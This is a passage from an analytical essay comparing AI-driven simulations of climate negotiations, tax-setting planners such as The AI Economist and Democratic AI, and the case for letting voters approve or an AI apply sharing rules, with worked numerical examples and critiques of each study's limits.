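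$$Y_i = (1-\Omega(T))\,A_i K_i^{\alpha} L_i^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $K_i$ is the region's capital, $L_i$ its labour and $A_i$ its technology, the exponent $\alpha$ sets how much capital matters relative to labour, and $\Omega(T)$ is the share of output that warming destroys. The region must also pay for its own emission cuts. Its reward rises with consumption per head, though more slowly as the region gets richer, and falls when other regions put tariffs on its goods.

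The regions' economies affect the climate only through their combined emissions, so each region has a strong incentive to free-ride. If all 27 regions suffered equally from warming, a region whose cuts prevented damage worth 100 would receive less than 4 of that benefit but pay the whole cost of the cuts.

A conventional RICE run avoids the problem by having one optimiser solve for all the regions together, often with "Negishi weights", which are set so that moving money from rich regions to poor ones would not improve the solution. RICE-N instead trains the regions by reinforcement learning. One neural network plays all of them, and they behave differently only because it receives different inputs for each. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that this method loses the conventional solution's guarantee of being the best one under the model's assumptions. Its results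 can also change with the random starting point, whereas the conventional solution is the same every time.

The simpler of RICE-N's two negotiation procedures is bilateral. Each region sends every other region an offer with two numbers, the emission cut it promises and the cut it wants in return. The other region accepts or rejects the offer. Each region must then make the highest cut it has agreed to.

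Even the bargaining leaves some room for free-riding. Suppose cuts run from level 0 to level 9. Region P promises Q level 4 in return for level 6, and Q accepts. Region R offers P level 5 in return for level 7. If P refuses, it is committed to level 4, Q to level 6 and R to nothing. If P accepts, its commitment rises to level 7, and Q benefits from the extra cuts without having asked for them or promised more in return.

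Once a region agrees to a commitment, the software removes every lower level from its options until the next round, so P, having agreed to 7, can choose 8 but not 6. A region can avoid this only by refusing beforehand, and it may refuse every offer it receives. In the 2022 version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues stress that no central authority can make countries keep climate agreements. The simulation is consistent with this in letting regions refuse agreements, but not in forcing them to keep the ones they accept.

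### Clubs and tariffs

Participants can also enforce an agreement themselves, through trade. Wozny, Renting and colleagues (2023), in *AI4GCC*, designed one such procedure, the Basic Club, for a competition to find better negotiation rules for RICE-N. They borrowed from the EU's border levy and from Nordhaus's 2015 proposal that a group of countries agree on a common climate effort and put a uniform tariff on goods from countries outside it.

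Every five years, the regions propose levels of emission cuts and accept or reject one another's proposals. Each commits to the highest level it has accepted, and regions committed to the same level form a club. An exporter's level sets a threshold for the tariffs it faces. In the two examples that Wozny and colleagues give, the threshold is ten minus that level. A region at level 7 therefore faces a tariff of at least 3 from clubs at higher levels and at most 3 from clubs at the same level or lower. If it moves up to level 8, the threshold falls to 2.

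Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared bilateral negotiation and the Basic Club with a world in which regions do not negotiate. Both procedures significantly reduced warming, slightly reduced production and spread the cost of emission cuts more equitably. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the regions' levels of effort also became more equal, and a club backed by border tariffs sustained itself in the set-ups tested. The two procedures produced materially different climates and economies from the same starting point. If this result holds, the bargaining rules are a policy choice that governments could compare in advance.

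The competition entry gives figures for an earlier version:

| Rules | Warming over a century (°C) |
|---|---|
| No negotiation | 4.43 |
| Basic Club, members may defect | 3.20 |
| Basic Club | 2.09 |

In the second row, a region can join a club and then openly decide not to make the cuts. That option reduces the club's benefit by nearly half, since warming falls by 1.23°C instead of 2.34°C. In the third row, a region can shirk only by proposing or accepting low levels. The 2.09°C figure assumes that members keep their word.

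Wozny and colleagues also found that RICE-N's sanctions did not affect the regions' rewards as expected, and they wanted this fixed before anyone tested how well clubs withstand defections by large members. Tariffs were supposed to make the club work. With that part of the model in doubt, the locked options may account for much of the difference between 4.43°C and 2.09°C. The later finding that clubs sustain themselves is better evidence for tariffs, but it also applies only to the set-ups that Zhang and colleagues ran.

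The simulations left much of the choice between the two versions to the team's judgement. The club that permits defection struck the best balance between output and temperature in the model, but Wozny and colleagues recommended the stricter club because they did not believe the model's damage estimates reflected the real effects of an extra degree of warming.

Other researchers have tried different rules in the same model. Dai (2023), in *Explore the possibility of advancing climate negotiations*, proposed that countries bargain through existing trade groups, in something like a customs union whose members must also cut emissions. Heitzig and colleagues proposed conditional commitments, in which a country promises a certain effort if others promise theirs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes this as an attempt to make participation more stable.

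### Who pays for the club

Wozny and colleagues ran the version with defection 40 times and checked which regions bore the highest costs.

| Characteristic of the region | Correlation with the cost of its emission cuts |
|---|---|
| Carbon released per unit of output | 0.94 |
| Capital | −0.26 |
| Output | −0.25 |
| Level of technology | −0.40 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that cost rises in exact step with the characteristic, and −1 that it falls in exact step. The first row is unsurprising, because more polluting economies have more to clean up. The other correlations are weaker, but they all show that regions with less capital, less output or worse technology tend to pay more, which is nearly the opposite of sharing costs by ability to pay.

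The result is consistent with the more even costs that Zhang and colleagues report, because costs can become more equal than they were without negotiation and still fall more heavily on the poor. A rule that makes every region cut emissions by the same percentage would look very even by some measures, but it would be fair under few of the principles in the debate over fair shares.

Wozny and colleagues warn that their proposal could hurt the least developed countries (LDCs), which export to richer markets but have little clean industry and in some cases lack the administrative capacity to tax carbon themselves. Exempting them would encourage polluting industries to move there. The team would rather spend the tariff revenue on these countries and share technology with them, and fears that the scheme could otherwise become "a simple tax on LDCs". Zhang and colleagues, who include Wozny, repeat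 the warning in the 2025 paper.

The 2023 version of RICE-N had no way for regions to transfer technology or redistribute wealth, so the team could use the simulation to find the problem but not to test its remedy. This matters for the argument that simulation lets governments try agreements before signing them, because a poor country deciding whether to join would most want to know about the compensation.

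Some objections to a club don't show up in a simulation. World Trade Organization rules generally forbid a country to charge different tariffs on the same good from different members. Wozny and colleagues think a club could use the exception for conserving exhaustible natural resources, and they cite a 1998 ruling on American restrictions on shrimp imports as precedent. They also argue that a uniform tariff is easier to run than the EU's levy, because nobody has to work out how much carbon was emitted in making each product. A treaty lawyer would have to judge both points.

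### Promises that countries can break

The four-country model by Moll-Elsborg and colleagues addresses enforcement more directly, because its countries can break their promises. The researchers varied the fine for doing so and trained the countries three times at each level.

| Fine | Joint score | Peak warming (°C) | Average effort accepted per country |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −89.50 to −88.15 | 1.54 to 1.56 | not reported |
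| Low | −85.86 to −85.10 | 1.47 to 1.48 | 0.11 to 0.68 |
| Medium | −85.57 to −85.25 | 1.47 | 0.19 to 0.83 |
| High | −88.53 to −85.71 | 1.47 to 1.48 | 0 to 0.32 |

The joint score adds up the four countries' climate damage and policy costs, excluding fines. Scores closer to zero are better. If all four countries make equal effort, the score is −87.12. The trained countries scored worse than that without fines and better with a low or medium fine. A medium fine also eliminated violations.

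Such a small fine can work in this model because countries gain little by cheating. A country that cut its effort while the others kept to equal effort gained only 0.09 over the whole run. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues report total fines of 0.05 to 0.15 for the 5 to 15 commitments broken under the low fine, which suggests a fine of about 0.01 for each. At that rate, breaking one commitment a year for seventy years would bring fines of about 0.7. Real countries may have far more to gain by cheating than the simulated ones did.

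Failing to cooperate lowered the joint score more when climate damage was higher. Without fines, the score was about 1% worse than under equal effort when the researchers assumed low damage, and 8 to 10% worse when they assumed high damage. Even with high damage, the countries did not learn to cooperate without a penalty. A country that reduced its effort in the high-damage world gained 0.29, while each of the other three lost 0.41.

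The countries generally promised less under the high fine than under the medium one, but peak warming was practically the same. The joint score tended to be lower under the high fine, although the best high-fine run scored close to the medium-fine runs. With only three runs for each setting, this is a reason to study heavy penalties more closely but hardly a reason to reject them.

The model deducts the fine from the offender's score, so no country has to impose it. In the real world, some government would have to collect it and risk a quarrel with a trading partner. With a club's tariffs, it is at least clear who punishes whom. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues acknowledge that the Paris Agreement relies mainly on transparency, reputation and reciprocity, but their model does not represent reputation as a separate force.

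### What full cooperation could achieve

Negotiators also need to know what they should be aiming for. Biswas and colleagues designed JUSTICE partly in response to the criticism that integrated assessment models suggest policies that disadvantage developing countries, and that reducing everything to one objective favours the most powerful parties. Each of the 100 training runs combined global temperature $T$ and global output $Y$ with a different weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

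$$w\,(-T) + (1-w)\,Y$$

The resulting 22 policies form an approximate Pareto set, from which a government can choose according to how much weight it gives to limiting warming and to economic growth.

Adding up the objectives in this way can miss reasonable compromises. In an invented example, one policy leads to 2.0°C of warming and an output of 95, another to 2.5°C and 100, and a third to 2.3°C and 97. None beats another on both measures, yet no choice of $w$ gives the middle policy the highest score. At 2.3°C, a straight line between the two extremes gives an output of 98, which is more than the middle policy's 97. Any weighting that favours the middle policy over one extreme therefore favours the other extreme even more. A negotiator might still want the middle policy, perhaps because both sides could accept it. Imperfect training may produce some policies of this sort by chance, but the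 method does not search for them.

The compromise policy in JUSTICE had more equal regional emissions than the standard RICE50+ solution, but equality between regions is a poor measure of fairness. Suppose the three invented countries used earlier to compare the criteria halve their joint emissions to 2.1 Gt a year and emit 0.7 Gt each. The Gini index of their emissions is then zero. Country B, with 500 million people, has cut its emissions by 77%, to 1.4 tonnes per person. Rich country A has cut by 30% and still emits 7 tonnes per person, while poor country C could more than triple its emissions. C's increase may be fair under some criteria, but it is hard to find one that justifies B's cut.

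JUSTICE also cannot show whether an agreement would hold among self-interested regions, because its regions all share one reward. It is better suited to showing how much a fully cooperative world could achieve. RICE-N, whose regions are selfish, could then show how far a given set of rules falls short of that, although the two models differ in so many ways that simply subtracting one result from the other would be misleading.

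### Searching for a package that everyone prefers

The simulation by Thiessen, Bunzl and Beaumont, which the Toda Peace Institute published in March 2026, starts from what the parties want. AI agents represent six blocs: the Global North, China and Russia, other large emerging emitters, the Global South, small island states, and the least developed countries. The researchers supervised the agents' preferences, which are based on public positions and economic data from late 2025.

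The blocs negotiate emission cuts, penalties, technology sharing, verification and money all at once. For each issue, each bloc's agent enters how satisfied the bloc would be with every possible outcome and how much the issue matters compared with the others. No bloc can see another's entries. A round of blind bidding then produces a provisional deal, called the baseline, and the software searches for a better one.

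It does so by looking for the package $x$ that gives the largest gain to whichever bloc gains least:

$$\max_x \; \min_i \; \text{gain}_i(x)$$

where a bloc's gain is its improvement relative to the baseline. Suppose one package improves three parties' positions by 10%, 10% and 2%, and another by 5%, 4% and 4%. The software picks the second, although the first has the larger total. Bundling the issues makes such improvements easier to find. A bloc that finds emission cuts expensive might accept them in return for technology that costs another bloc little to share.

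All six blocs were better off under the final package than under the baseline. Together they cut emissions by 6.4 Gt of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, about 12% of the global total. The estimated benefits approached a trillion dollars a year, roughly 30% better than the baseline. The 30% figure depends heavily on the starting point. Thiessen and colleagues deliberately stopped the bidding after three sessions, which left plenty of room for improvement, and the later gain might have been much smaller if the bidding had gone on longer.

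A more interesting result concerns the package's global climate fund, which draws on a Tobin tax, a small levy on currency trades. When the researchers removed the fund, they could find no combination of cuts, policies and timetables that the other blocs would accept and that left the Global South better off than its alternative. This finding rests on the assumption that the simulated South loses from cutting emissions unless somebody compensates it. If that is true of the actual South, climate finance is a condition of agreement, and donors who treat it as charity are misreading the negotiation. RICE-N's 2023 simulation could not have tested this idea because its regions had no climate fund.

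Parties might gain by misstating their preferences, although Thiessen and colleagues say that the software rewards accuracy. Suppose two parties share an extra 90 units of money and each reports one point of satisfaction per unit. A rule that favours whoever gains least gives them 45 each. If one party falsely reports only half a point per unit, the same rule gives it 60 and leaves the other with 30, since both then appear to gain 30 points. Putting everyone's satisfaction on a common scale would stop this trick, but a party could still exaggerate how much it dislikes a concession. The simulated blocs had no chance to misstate their preferences, because the researchers supervised them.

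The blocs also could not defect. The proposal assumes that countries pass the necessary laws in advance and start on the same day, which is meant to remove the fear of moving first. Thiessen and colleagues argue that no participant could then gain by free-riding, but the other simulations give grounds for scepticism. A common start date protects a country's industry from competitors that have not yet acted, but does not remove the incentive to free-ride. In the model by Moll-Elsborg and colleagues, all four countries begin in the same year and still free-ride.

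Two of the three researchers also have a stake in the approach. The software's main ideas come from Thiessen's doctoral research, and Bunzl co-wrote a book promoting Simpol, the campaign for simultaneous policies that relies on voters to push governments into taking part.

### The uses that researchers claim and disclaim

Zhang and colleagues present RICE-N as a more realistic way to explore how negotiation strategies might work. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues hope their framework will help assess how countries may respond to an agreement before it is adopted, but they claim support only for "qualitative statements about mechanisms, not quantitative predictions about countries". This distinction fits the evidence, because some penalty worked better than none in all three runs with a low or medium fine, but the exact size of a useful fine does not apply outside the model.

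Wozny and colleagues more boldly recommend that countries form clubs that trade freely among their members, charge a uniform tariff on goods from outside and spend the revenue on developing countries that suffer as a result. They also call a literal reading of the model's output an ethical risk and remind policymakers that the simulation differs from reality. Their recommendations draw on Nordhaus and the debate about the EU's levy as well as on the simulation, and using the simulation alongside other sources in this way seems right. A minister who relied on the 2.09°C figure alone would be trusting a model whose sanctions did not work properly.

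Thiessen and colleagues recommend the procedure that produced their package, but they do not endorse its content, including the Tobin tax. They want funders to pay for "safe-to-fail" trials alongside the UN talks, and organisers to lay out all the linked issues in one framework before each conference. National parliaments would keep the power to turn any deal into law. As a next step, Thiessen and colleagues suggest shadow negotiations in which people from the six groups enter their own preferences. Researchers could then compare the resulting package with the AI agents' package and see whether the Global South still refuses to sign without a fund.

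## The case for AI-designed sharing rules that people vote on

When agreements are tested on simulated countries, people still do most of the drafting, and they can try only a few drafts. A tax schedule with seven income brackets, each taxed at a multiple of 5% from 0% to 100%, has about 1.8 billion possible versions. A planner agent can search many more of these than a parliament can debate, because it can try a rule on simulated taxpayers, adjust it and try again millions of times.

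Some researchers would let an AI planner search for a sharing rule and then ask people to vote on what it finds. The voters first live under the new rule, at least in a game, and then choose between it and an alternative. Votes can also guide the search itself. Karten and colleagues had their planner divide each worker's utility by income, and so decided themselves how much a gain to a poor worker should count. If a planner is trained to win votes, its designers can leave more of that judgement to the voters.

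This work belongs to mechanism design, the branch of economics about designing rules (for auctions, taxes or elections) that produce a good result even when people pursue their own interests. Tacchetti and colleagues, some of whom worked on the two best-known projects in the area, call it "deep mechanism design" when researchers use deep neural networks to find such rules.

### The AI Economist

The earlier of those projects was a tax simulation built at the software company Salesforce between 2020 and 2022. It showed that a planner and the people it taxes could learn at the same time, but it did not involve voting.

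In the 2020 version of *The AI Economist*, four simulated workers walk around a map, gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses in return for coins. The least skilled worker earns 11.3 coins for a house and the most skilled earns 22.2. Each run has ten tax periods. The planner sets tax rates for seven income brackets at the start of each period, and the workers share the revenue equally at the end. The planner can see what the workers earn and own but not how skilled they are.

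To keep this joint learning stable, the researchers first trained the workers without taxes. They then introduced taxes and slowly raised the maximum rate from 10% to 100% while the workers and the planner learned together.

They compared the planner with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the best tax rate on an extra coin earned at income $z$:

$$\tau(z) = \frac{1-G(z)}{1-G(z)+\alpha(z)\,e(z)}$$

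Here $G(z)$ is the weight society puts on an extra coin for people earning more than $z$, relative to the average person. The term $\alpha(z)$ is large when a lot of income sits at $z$ compared with the number of people above it, and $e(z)$ measures how strongly people's earnings respond to tax. If $G$ is 0.4, $\alpha$ is 1.5 and $e$ is 0.5, the best tax rate is 44%. If earnings respond half as strongly, the best rate rises to 62%. Economists have trouble measuring how strongly earnings respond, and the formula assumes a simple economy in which everyone decides once how much to work.

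The planner scored 16% higher than the Saez formula on equality multiplied by productivity. Compared with having no taxes, it raised equality by 47% and lowered output by 11%. The size of the advantage depends on the set-up. The 2021 version of *The AI Economist* reports a 12% gain on the same measure and 8% on another measure of welfare. As a check, that version also tests the planner in a one-step economy that satisfies Saez's assumptions, where it arrived at practically the same tax rates as the formula.

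Without any instruction, the simulated workers learned to lower their taxes by alternating between high and low incomes, under both the planner's taxes and Saez's. For example, if the rate is 40% on the first 100 coins earned in a period and 20% on anything above that, a worker who earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 80 in tax, while one who earns 200 in the first and nothing in the second pays 60. The planner still kept its lead. An analyst using a formula that considers one period at a time would have missed this loophole.

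The researchers then tested one fixed schedule from the planner on people, who played a simplified version of the game online for money. The schedule did about as well as Saez's on equality times productivity, so the 16% advantage from the simulation did not appear with human players. It did better than all the alternatives on a measure that gives more weight to the poor. The human game had no trading because the researchers could not build a usable interface for it. Some players also used their houses to block others from reaching wood and stone, which the simulated workers did not do.

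The team wrote that it did not endorse the schedule "for use in the real economy", although it hoped that governments would one day use such tools. It also warned that someone could manipulate a future version to increase inequality and hide this behind the results of an AI system. A vote by the people affected would give some protection, since people who have lived under a rule have at least seen how much they received under it.

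### One round under three rules

A team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made the vote central to its method in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, published in July 2022. The study's preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), describes the training and the votes in more detail.

Four people play a ten-round game. In each round, every player receives some coins, keeps part of them and pays the rest into a common fund. The fund grows by a factor of 1.6, and a "referee" divides it among the players. One player always starts each round with 10 coins. The other three start with equal amounts of 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins, depending on the group.

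Suppose the rich player gets 10 coins and pays in 5, while each of the three poor players gets 4 and pays in all 4. The fund then holds 17 coins and grows to 27.2. The researchers used three standard rules for dividing it:

| Rule | Rich player is paid | Each poor player is paid | Rich player ends with | Each poor player ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 6.8 | 6.8 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| By contribution | 8.0 | 6.4 | 13.0 | 6.4 |
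| By share of endowment given | 3.9 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 7.8 |

The second rule, which the researchers call libertarian, gives each player 1.6 times what they put in. The third, called liberal egalitarian, sets shares in proportion to the fraction of their means that each player contributed. The rich player gave half of what they had and the others gave everything, so the shares are in the ratio 0.5 to 1 to 1 to 1.

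Each rule has a weakness. Under an equal split, a player who pays in one coin gets only 0.4 of a coin back, so players gain by free-riding. Payment by contribution removes that temptation but preserves the gap between rich and poor. Payment by share of endowment helps the poor players as long as the rich one cooperates, but the rich player in this example ends with 8.9 coins and could have kept 10 by paying in nothing. If the rich player does pay in nothing, the fund shrinks and each poor player is paid 6.4 coins instead of 7.8.

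In an experiment with 756 players, contributions fell over time when payouts were equal and rose when payouts were based on how much each player contributed. When payouts were based on the share of their endowment that players contributed, poor players quickly learned to contribute more, but rich players did not.

### Training a planner to win votes

Training a planner directly on people would have taken too long and cost too much, so the team first built imitation players, neural networks trained on games played by about 4,000 people to predict how much a person would contribute next.

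The imitation players also had to vote. In the early games, the best predictor of a person's vote was the payout relative to endowment. The team therefore gave each imitation player the following probability of preferring rule A to rule B, where $r$ is the player's payout divided by endowment, added up over ten rounds:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.4\,(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If the example round repeats ten times, a poor player has an $r$ of 19.4 when payment follows the share of endowment and 17.0 under the equal split. The formula gives a poor player a 97% chance of voting for the first rule and the rich player about a 2% chance, so the expected number of votes for it is 2.9 out of four. But if the rule leads the rich player to stop contributing, $r$ falls to 16.0 for each poor player, and the chance that a poor player still prefers it to the original equal split drops to 20%. A planner therefore has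 to keep the rich player contributing to win the poor players' votes.

To choose an opponent for the planner, the team ran a simulated tournament among many mixtures of the standard rules. The winner was payment by share of endowment. The planner then played more than five million simulated games, and after each batch, training adjusted its payout rule to increase its expected votes against the winning rule.

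The resulting rule resembles paying players according to the share of their endowment they contribute, with a penalty for free-riding. Players who contribute less than about half of their coins get almost nothing back. The planner had no memory between rounds, so its rule depends only on the current round's endowments and contributions. The team chose this design so that they could draw the whole rule as a chart and the planner could not track individual players.

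### How people voted

In the final test, new players played ten practice rounds with an equal split, then ten rounds under the planner's rule and ten under a rival rule, in random order. Nobody explained the rules to them, so they had to judge from experience. They then voted on which rule to use for four more paid rounds. A rule with three of the group's four votes had a 75% chance of being used, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

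| Rival | Votes for the planner's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal split | 66.2% |
| By contribution | 60.8% |
| By share of endowment given | 54.5% |
| Rule from a planner trained on rational players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 63.3% |

The figure in the third row may be slightly too high, because the preprint's breakdown of the same contest adds up to 951 of 1,768 votes, or 53.8%. The published version gives a different figure for the last row, 62.4%.

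To test whether the imitation players were worth building, the team trained another planner on simulated players that only maximised their own earnings (fourth row). This planner learned to pay nearly everything to the three poor players, who have three of the four votes. Rich human players soon stopped contributing, and the whole group earned less. When all four players had equal endowments, however, the two planners' rules were almost equally popular, so the human data seem to matter mainly where people start out unequal.

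For the last row, the team recruited 61 people who had played the game before, trained them for up to an hour and paid them £2 for every vote they won. They refereed groups with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4. They were more reluctant than the planner to give the rich player a low payout, and they gave the poor players too little credit for paying in most of what they had. They had practised on only a few simulated games. The contest shows that an extensively trained planner can beat briefly trained people, but it is weak evidence of how the planner would fare against experienced tax officials.

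The planner's rule did worst where inequality was greatest. In groups with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4 or 10, 2, 2 and 2, it won 47.4% of the votes against payment by share of endowment, and the team reports no reliable difference between the two rules. But it won 51.8% in the first type of group and only 43.5% in the second. If the 372 votes in the second type were independent, chance alone would produce a result that far from an even split less than 2% of the time. The votes were not independent, because the four members of each group shared one experience, so the evidence that people preferred the older rule is weaker than that. It still seems more likely than not that these groups preferred the older rule, which people could have written without the planner.

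In a questionnaire, players' beliefs about which referee would leave them personally better off predicted their votes far better than their views on fairness or cooperation did. The computer had assigned endowments at random, so rich players had not earned their extra coins. People might vote differently on a rule that takes from incomes they regard as earned.

The players also did not know which referee was an AI. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* acknowledges that they might have preferred a human if they had known, which bears on whether a planner could have the authority to allocate at all. The paper rejects "AI government" and proposes that AI help develop policies while elected representatives decide whether to carry them out.

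### A rule that voters can read

The fund in that game starts from nothing every round, but many real resources, such as fisheries and endowments, carry over from year to year and can run out. The 2025 study by Koster and colleagues uses a common pool of this kind. It starts at 200 units, cannot grow beyond that, and is gone for good if it falls to zero.

The researchers compared their planner with rules that mix an equal share and a share based on the previous round's contributions:

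$$\text{allocation}_i = w\,\frac{R}{4} + (1-w)\,R\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}$$

where $R$ is the size of the pool, $c_i$ is what player $i$ last put back, and $w$ sets the mixture. With $w=1$ everyone gets the same, free-riding pays, and the pool usually collapses. Only 5% of these games lasted forty rounds with all four players still receiving anything. With $w=0$, a player who once puts back nothing receives nothing in the next round, has nothing to put back after that, and stays shut out permanently. In 60% of these games at least one player lasted to the end, but in none did all four.

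The planner left players with a total about 150% larger than the $w=0$ rule did. The Gini index of what they kept was a little over 0.2, compared with nearly 0.4 under that rule. The planner cut off free-riders for roughly one to five rounds, then tempted them back with a generous offer. It also shared the pool more equally when it was large. Its designers had trained it only to maximise the total, so the greater equality was a by-product of keeping everyone in the game.

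Because this policy is hard to explain to voters, the researchers wrote a simple rule that copies its main feature, using the formula above with $w = (R/200)^{22}$. The rule bases shares mostly on what each player put back until the pool is almost full, then divides it equally. Suppose everyone receives 50 units from a full pool, three players put back 43 each and the fourth puts back nothing. The pool recovers to about 181 and $w$ is about 0.11, so the three get roughly 59 each in the next round and the fourth gets 5. If the three had put back 48 each, the pool would have filled up, $w$ would be 1, and everyone, including the free-rider, would get 50.

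In the next experiment, the simple rule left players with about as much as the planner did and divided it more equally. A retrained planner later left players with more in total than the simple rule did, but again with more inequality. Players nevertheless rated the simple rule as fairer and easier to understand and said they would rather play under it again.

That preference may partly reflect how the managers were explained. The researchers told players how the simple rule worked, but told those under the planner only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. The questionnaire is also less informative than the votes in the 2022 experiments, because each player had met only one manager, whereas the voters had tried both. Still, being easy to explain may be the best reason to prefer a simple rule when people will vote on it, since they can debate a formula before they adopt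 it and check afterwards whether officials followed it. Koster and colleagues also see such formulas as a way for machine learning to inform policymakers without replacing them.

### Language models as tax planners

Training a model to imitate human players requires thousands of recorded games, and most policies have no such records. Language models can play both taxpayers and planners without this data.

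Karten and colleagues used a small model with eight billion parameters for both the planner and the workers. The planner achieved more welfare when it changed taxes less often. With 128 steps between changes, it reached 90% of the best achievable welfare. With 8 steps, it reached 62.3%, because the workers had not yet adjusted to one tax schedule when the next began.

The planner did worse than Saez's solution, although the researchers describe it in their abstract as an improvement. With seven tax brackets, the planner raised social welfare by 93% compared with current US federal rates, and a schedule based on Saez's approach raised it by 114%. The Saez schedule had some advantage because the researchers found it by making small changes to the planner's own. Overall, the planner came within 10 to 35% of the Saez benchmark. That is respectable for a program that only reads a record of past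 attempts, and it suggests using a language model to find promising tax rates and a conventional method to refine them.

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *TaxAgent*, report a clearer success. They simulated 50 households for 120 months. Each household is a language model with a name, age, job and savings account. Every month it decides how willing it is to work and how much of its money to spend, and prices, wages and interest rates respond. The planner receives everyone's income and wealth, its own earlier tax rates, and recent figures for productivity and equality, and then sets seven new tax rates.

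For the first 40 months, the planner scored no higher on equality times productivity than the US system or Saez's formula. It overtook both between months 40 and 80 and stayed ahead. Inflation settled at about 8%, higher than under Saez's taxes, and unemployment was between 2 and 5%. Two other language models gave broadly similar results as the planner, although one's results worsened slightly after month 100.

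Wang and colleagues prompted the planner to aim for whatever it considered "best for society" and gave it "total freedom" over the rates. They did not specify how much lost output greater equality was worth, so the language model had to rely on its training for that judgement. Democratic AI was designed to get that judgement from voters, whereas Wang and colleagues held no vote and tested nothing on people.

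The two tax simulations also give conflicting results for abolishing taxes. In *The AI Economist*, it produces the highest output of any policy, while in Wang and colleagues' simulation it leads to low output, high unemployment and unstable prices. A voter choosing between tax schedules would want to know which result is closer to the truth, which depends on how well the simulated households represent real ones.

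### Can a majority vote to exploit a minority?

A planner trained to win votes may learn to favor a majority at the expense of everyone else. Suppose four people share a fixed sum of 24 coins. A rule that gives three of them 8 coins each and the fourth nothing would beat an equal split of 6 coins each by three votes to one, so the planner will tend to find that rule.

Karten and colleagues saw something like this among simulated voters. In one version of their economy, workers elected a planner every tax year after reading the candidates' platforms and proposed taxes. In a society of three, two workers kept voting each other into office, though nobody had programmed them to form a coalition. Their utility stayed around 8,000, while the third worker's was about 25% lower. In a society of 100, power changed hands almost every year, and welfare rose or slowly fell depending on how good each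 winner's taxes were. Rotation gives a losing group some chance of winning later, but two of three voters can keep themselves in charge indefinitely by voting together.

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* acknowledges this problem and offers two replies. The first is that the poor outnumber the rich in most societies, so a majority vote on how to share wealth tends to favour those who have less. This argument has some force for income tax, but not for a small region that floods every year or for people with a rare and expensive illness, because they are both badly off and outnumbered.

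The other reply is that designers could build protection for minorities into the planner's objective, much as constitutions put some rights beyond the reach of a majority. The preprint notes that the method allows this, without recommending it. Suppose the designers guarantee everyone at least 4 of the 24 coins. The planner can then offer three people 6.67 coins each and the fourth exactly 4, and it still wins by three votes to one. The fourth person's share depends entirely on the minimum the designers choose. The minimum does protect the minority, but setting it requires the designers to make a moral judgement that was supposed to be left to the vote.

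The rich player in the game could also protect themselves by withholding contributions. The planner trained on rational players followed a policy of exploiting the rich, which failed because they stopped paying in. Withholding gives some defence to anyone whose contribution the others need, but not to a poor country that emits very little and has no money to contribute. Majority rule combined with the threat to withhold payment may therefore protect a rich minority better than a poor one.

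For climate costs, the outcome also depends on who gets to vote. Suppose the invented countries A, B and C vote on how to divide the $100bn bill from the earlier example, and people choose whichever rule costs their own country least. If every person has a vote, B's 500 million people outnumber the other 200 million and choose to divide the bill by past emissions, which costs A $60bn. If every country has one vote, division by national income beats each of the other three rules by two votes to one, and A pays $45bn. A planner trained on the first electorate would learn a different rule from one trained on the second, even though the countries, emissions and preferences are the same.

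Neither electorate exists. The UN climate talks work by consensus, and a country that dislikes the result can refuse to join. The players in these experiments could withhold their coins but could not leave the game. A planner meant for climate negotiations would therefore need to train on simulated countries that can leave, and to count a rule as a failure if the countries that provide most of the money leave.

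## The case for letting an AI make the allocation itself

Governments can walk away from a sharing rule even after it wins a vote. The boldest supporters of machine allocation would therefore have governments agree beforehand on what the system should aim for and how to correct it. Each allocation would then take effect without anyone approving it. The appeal is clear to anyone waiting for money from the loss and damage fund, which still has no long-term allocation system.

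Supporters argue that an AI has no national interest, applies the same rule to similar cases, works fast, and takes in more data than any delegation could read. They also argue that it would end the recurring deadlocks between human negotiators. The strength of each argument depends on what governments hand over to the AI.

### Applying a formula and choosing one

Governments have long used formulas to settle political questions. After the 1920 census, the US Congress could not agree on how to redistribute seats in the House of Representatives among the states, and it did not redistribute them for the rest of the decade. A 1929 law made the process automatic. Since 1941, a formula called the method of equal proportions has determined how many seats each state gets after every census, and Congress does not vote on the result.

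Congress voted on the formula for apportioning House seats, and members knew what was at stake. Compared with its main rival, the formula moved one seat from Michigan to Arkansas, and the vote largely followed party lines. States can also challenge the formula in court. Montana did so after losing one of its two seats following the 1990 census, and the Supreme Court upheld the formula in 1992.

Countries also use a formula to share a burden. The United Nations divides its regular budget mainly by national income, with discounts for poor and indebted members, a minimum share of 0.001% and a maximum of 22%. The maximum was 25% until 2000, when members lowered it under pressure from the United States, the only country it affected. The formula also doesn't guarantee payment, and the United States has often been far behind on its contributions.

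An AI can take over much more than the arithmetic:

| What people settle | What the machine settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, formula and data | The arithmetic | Seats in the US House |
| Goal and cut-off point | An estimate of each person's need | Togo's pandemic cash transfers |
| Goal | The formula | Tax schedules in *The AI Economist* |
| A general wish for a good result | The goal and the formula | The tax planner of Wang and colleagues |

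Suppose countries A, B and C ask a program to divide their $100bn climate bill by past emissions. The program can only return $60bn, $35bn and $5bn, and a clerk can check the answer. If they ask an AI to divide the bill "fairly", A's share could be $24bn or $60bn, depending on which criterion the system adopts. A's diplomats would struggle to tell a mistake from a moral judgement they dislike.

### How much the defenders would delegate

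Few academic defenders want to let an AI choose the goals. The political theorist Henrik Skaug Sætra went further than most in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (2020), which considers an AI that forms policy for a whole society. He examined five objections, including the loss of participation, transparency and accountability, and concluded that none defeats the idea. His conditions are that people keep control over society's direction and fundamental goals, and that there are mechanisms for control and backup. He also assumed that the AI would be good at making policy.

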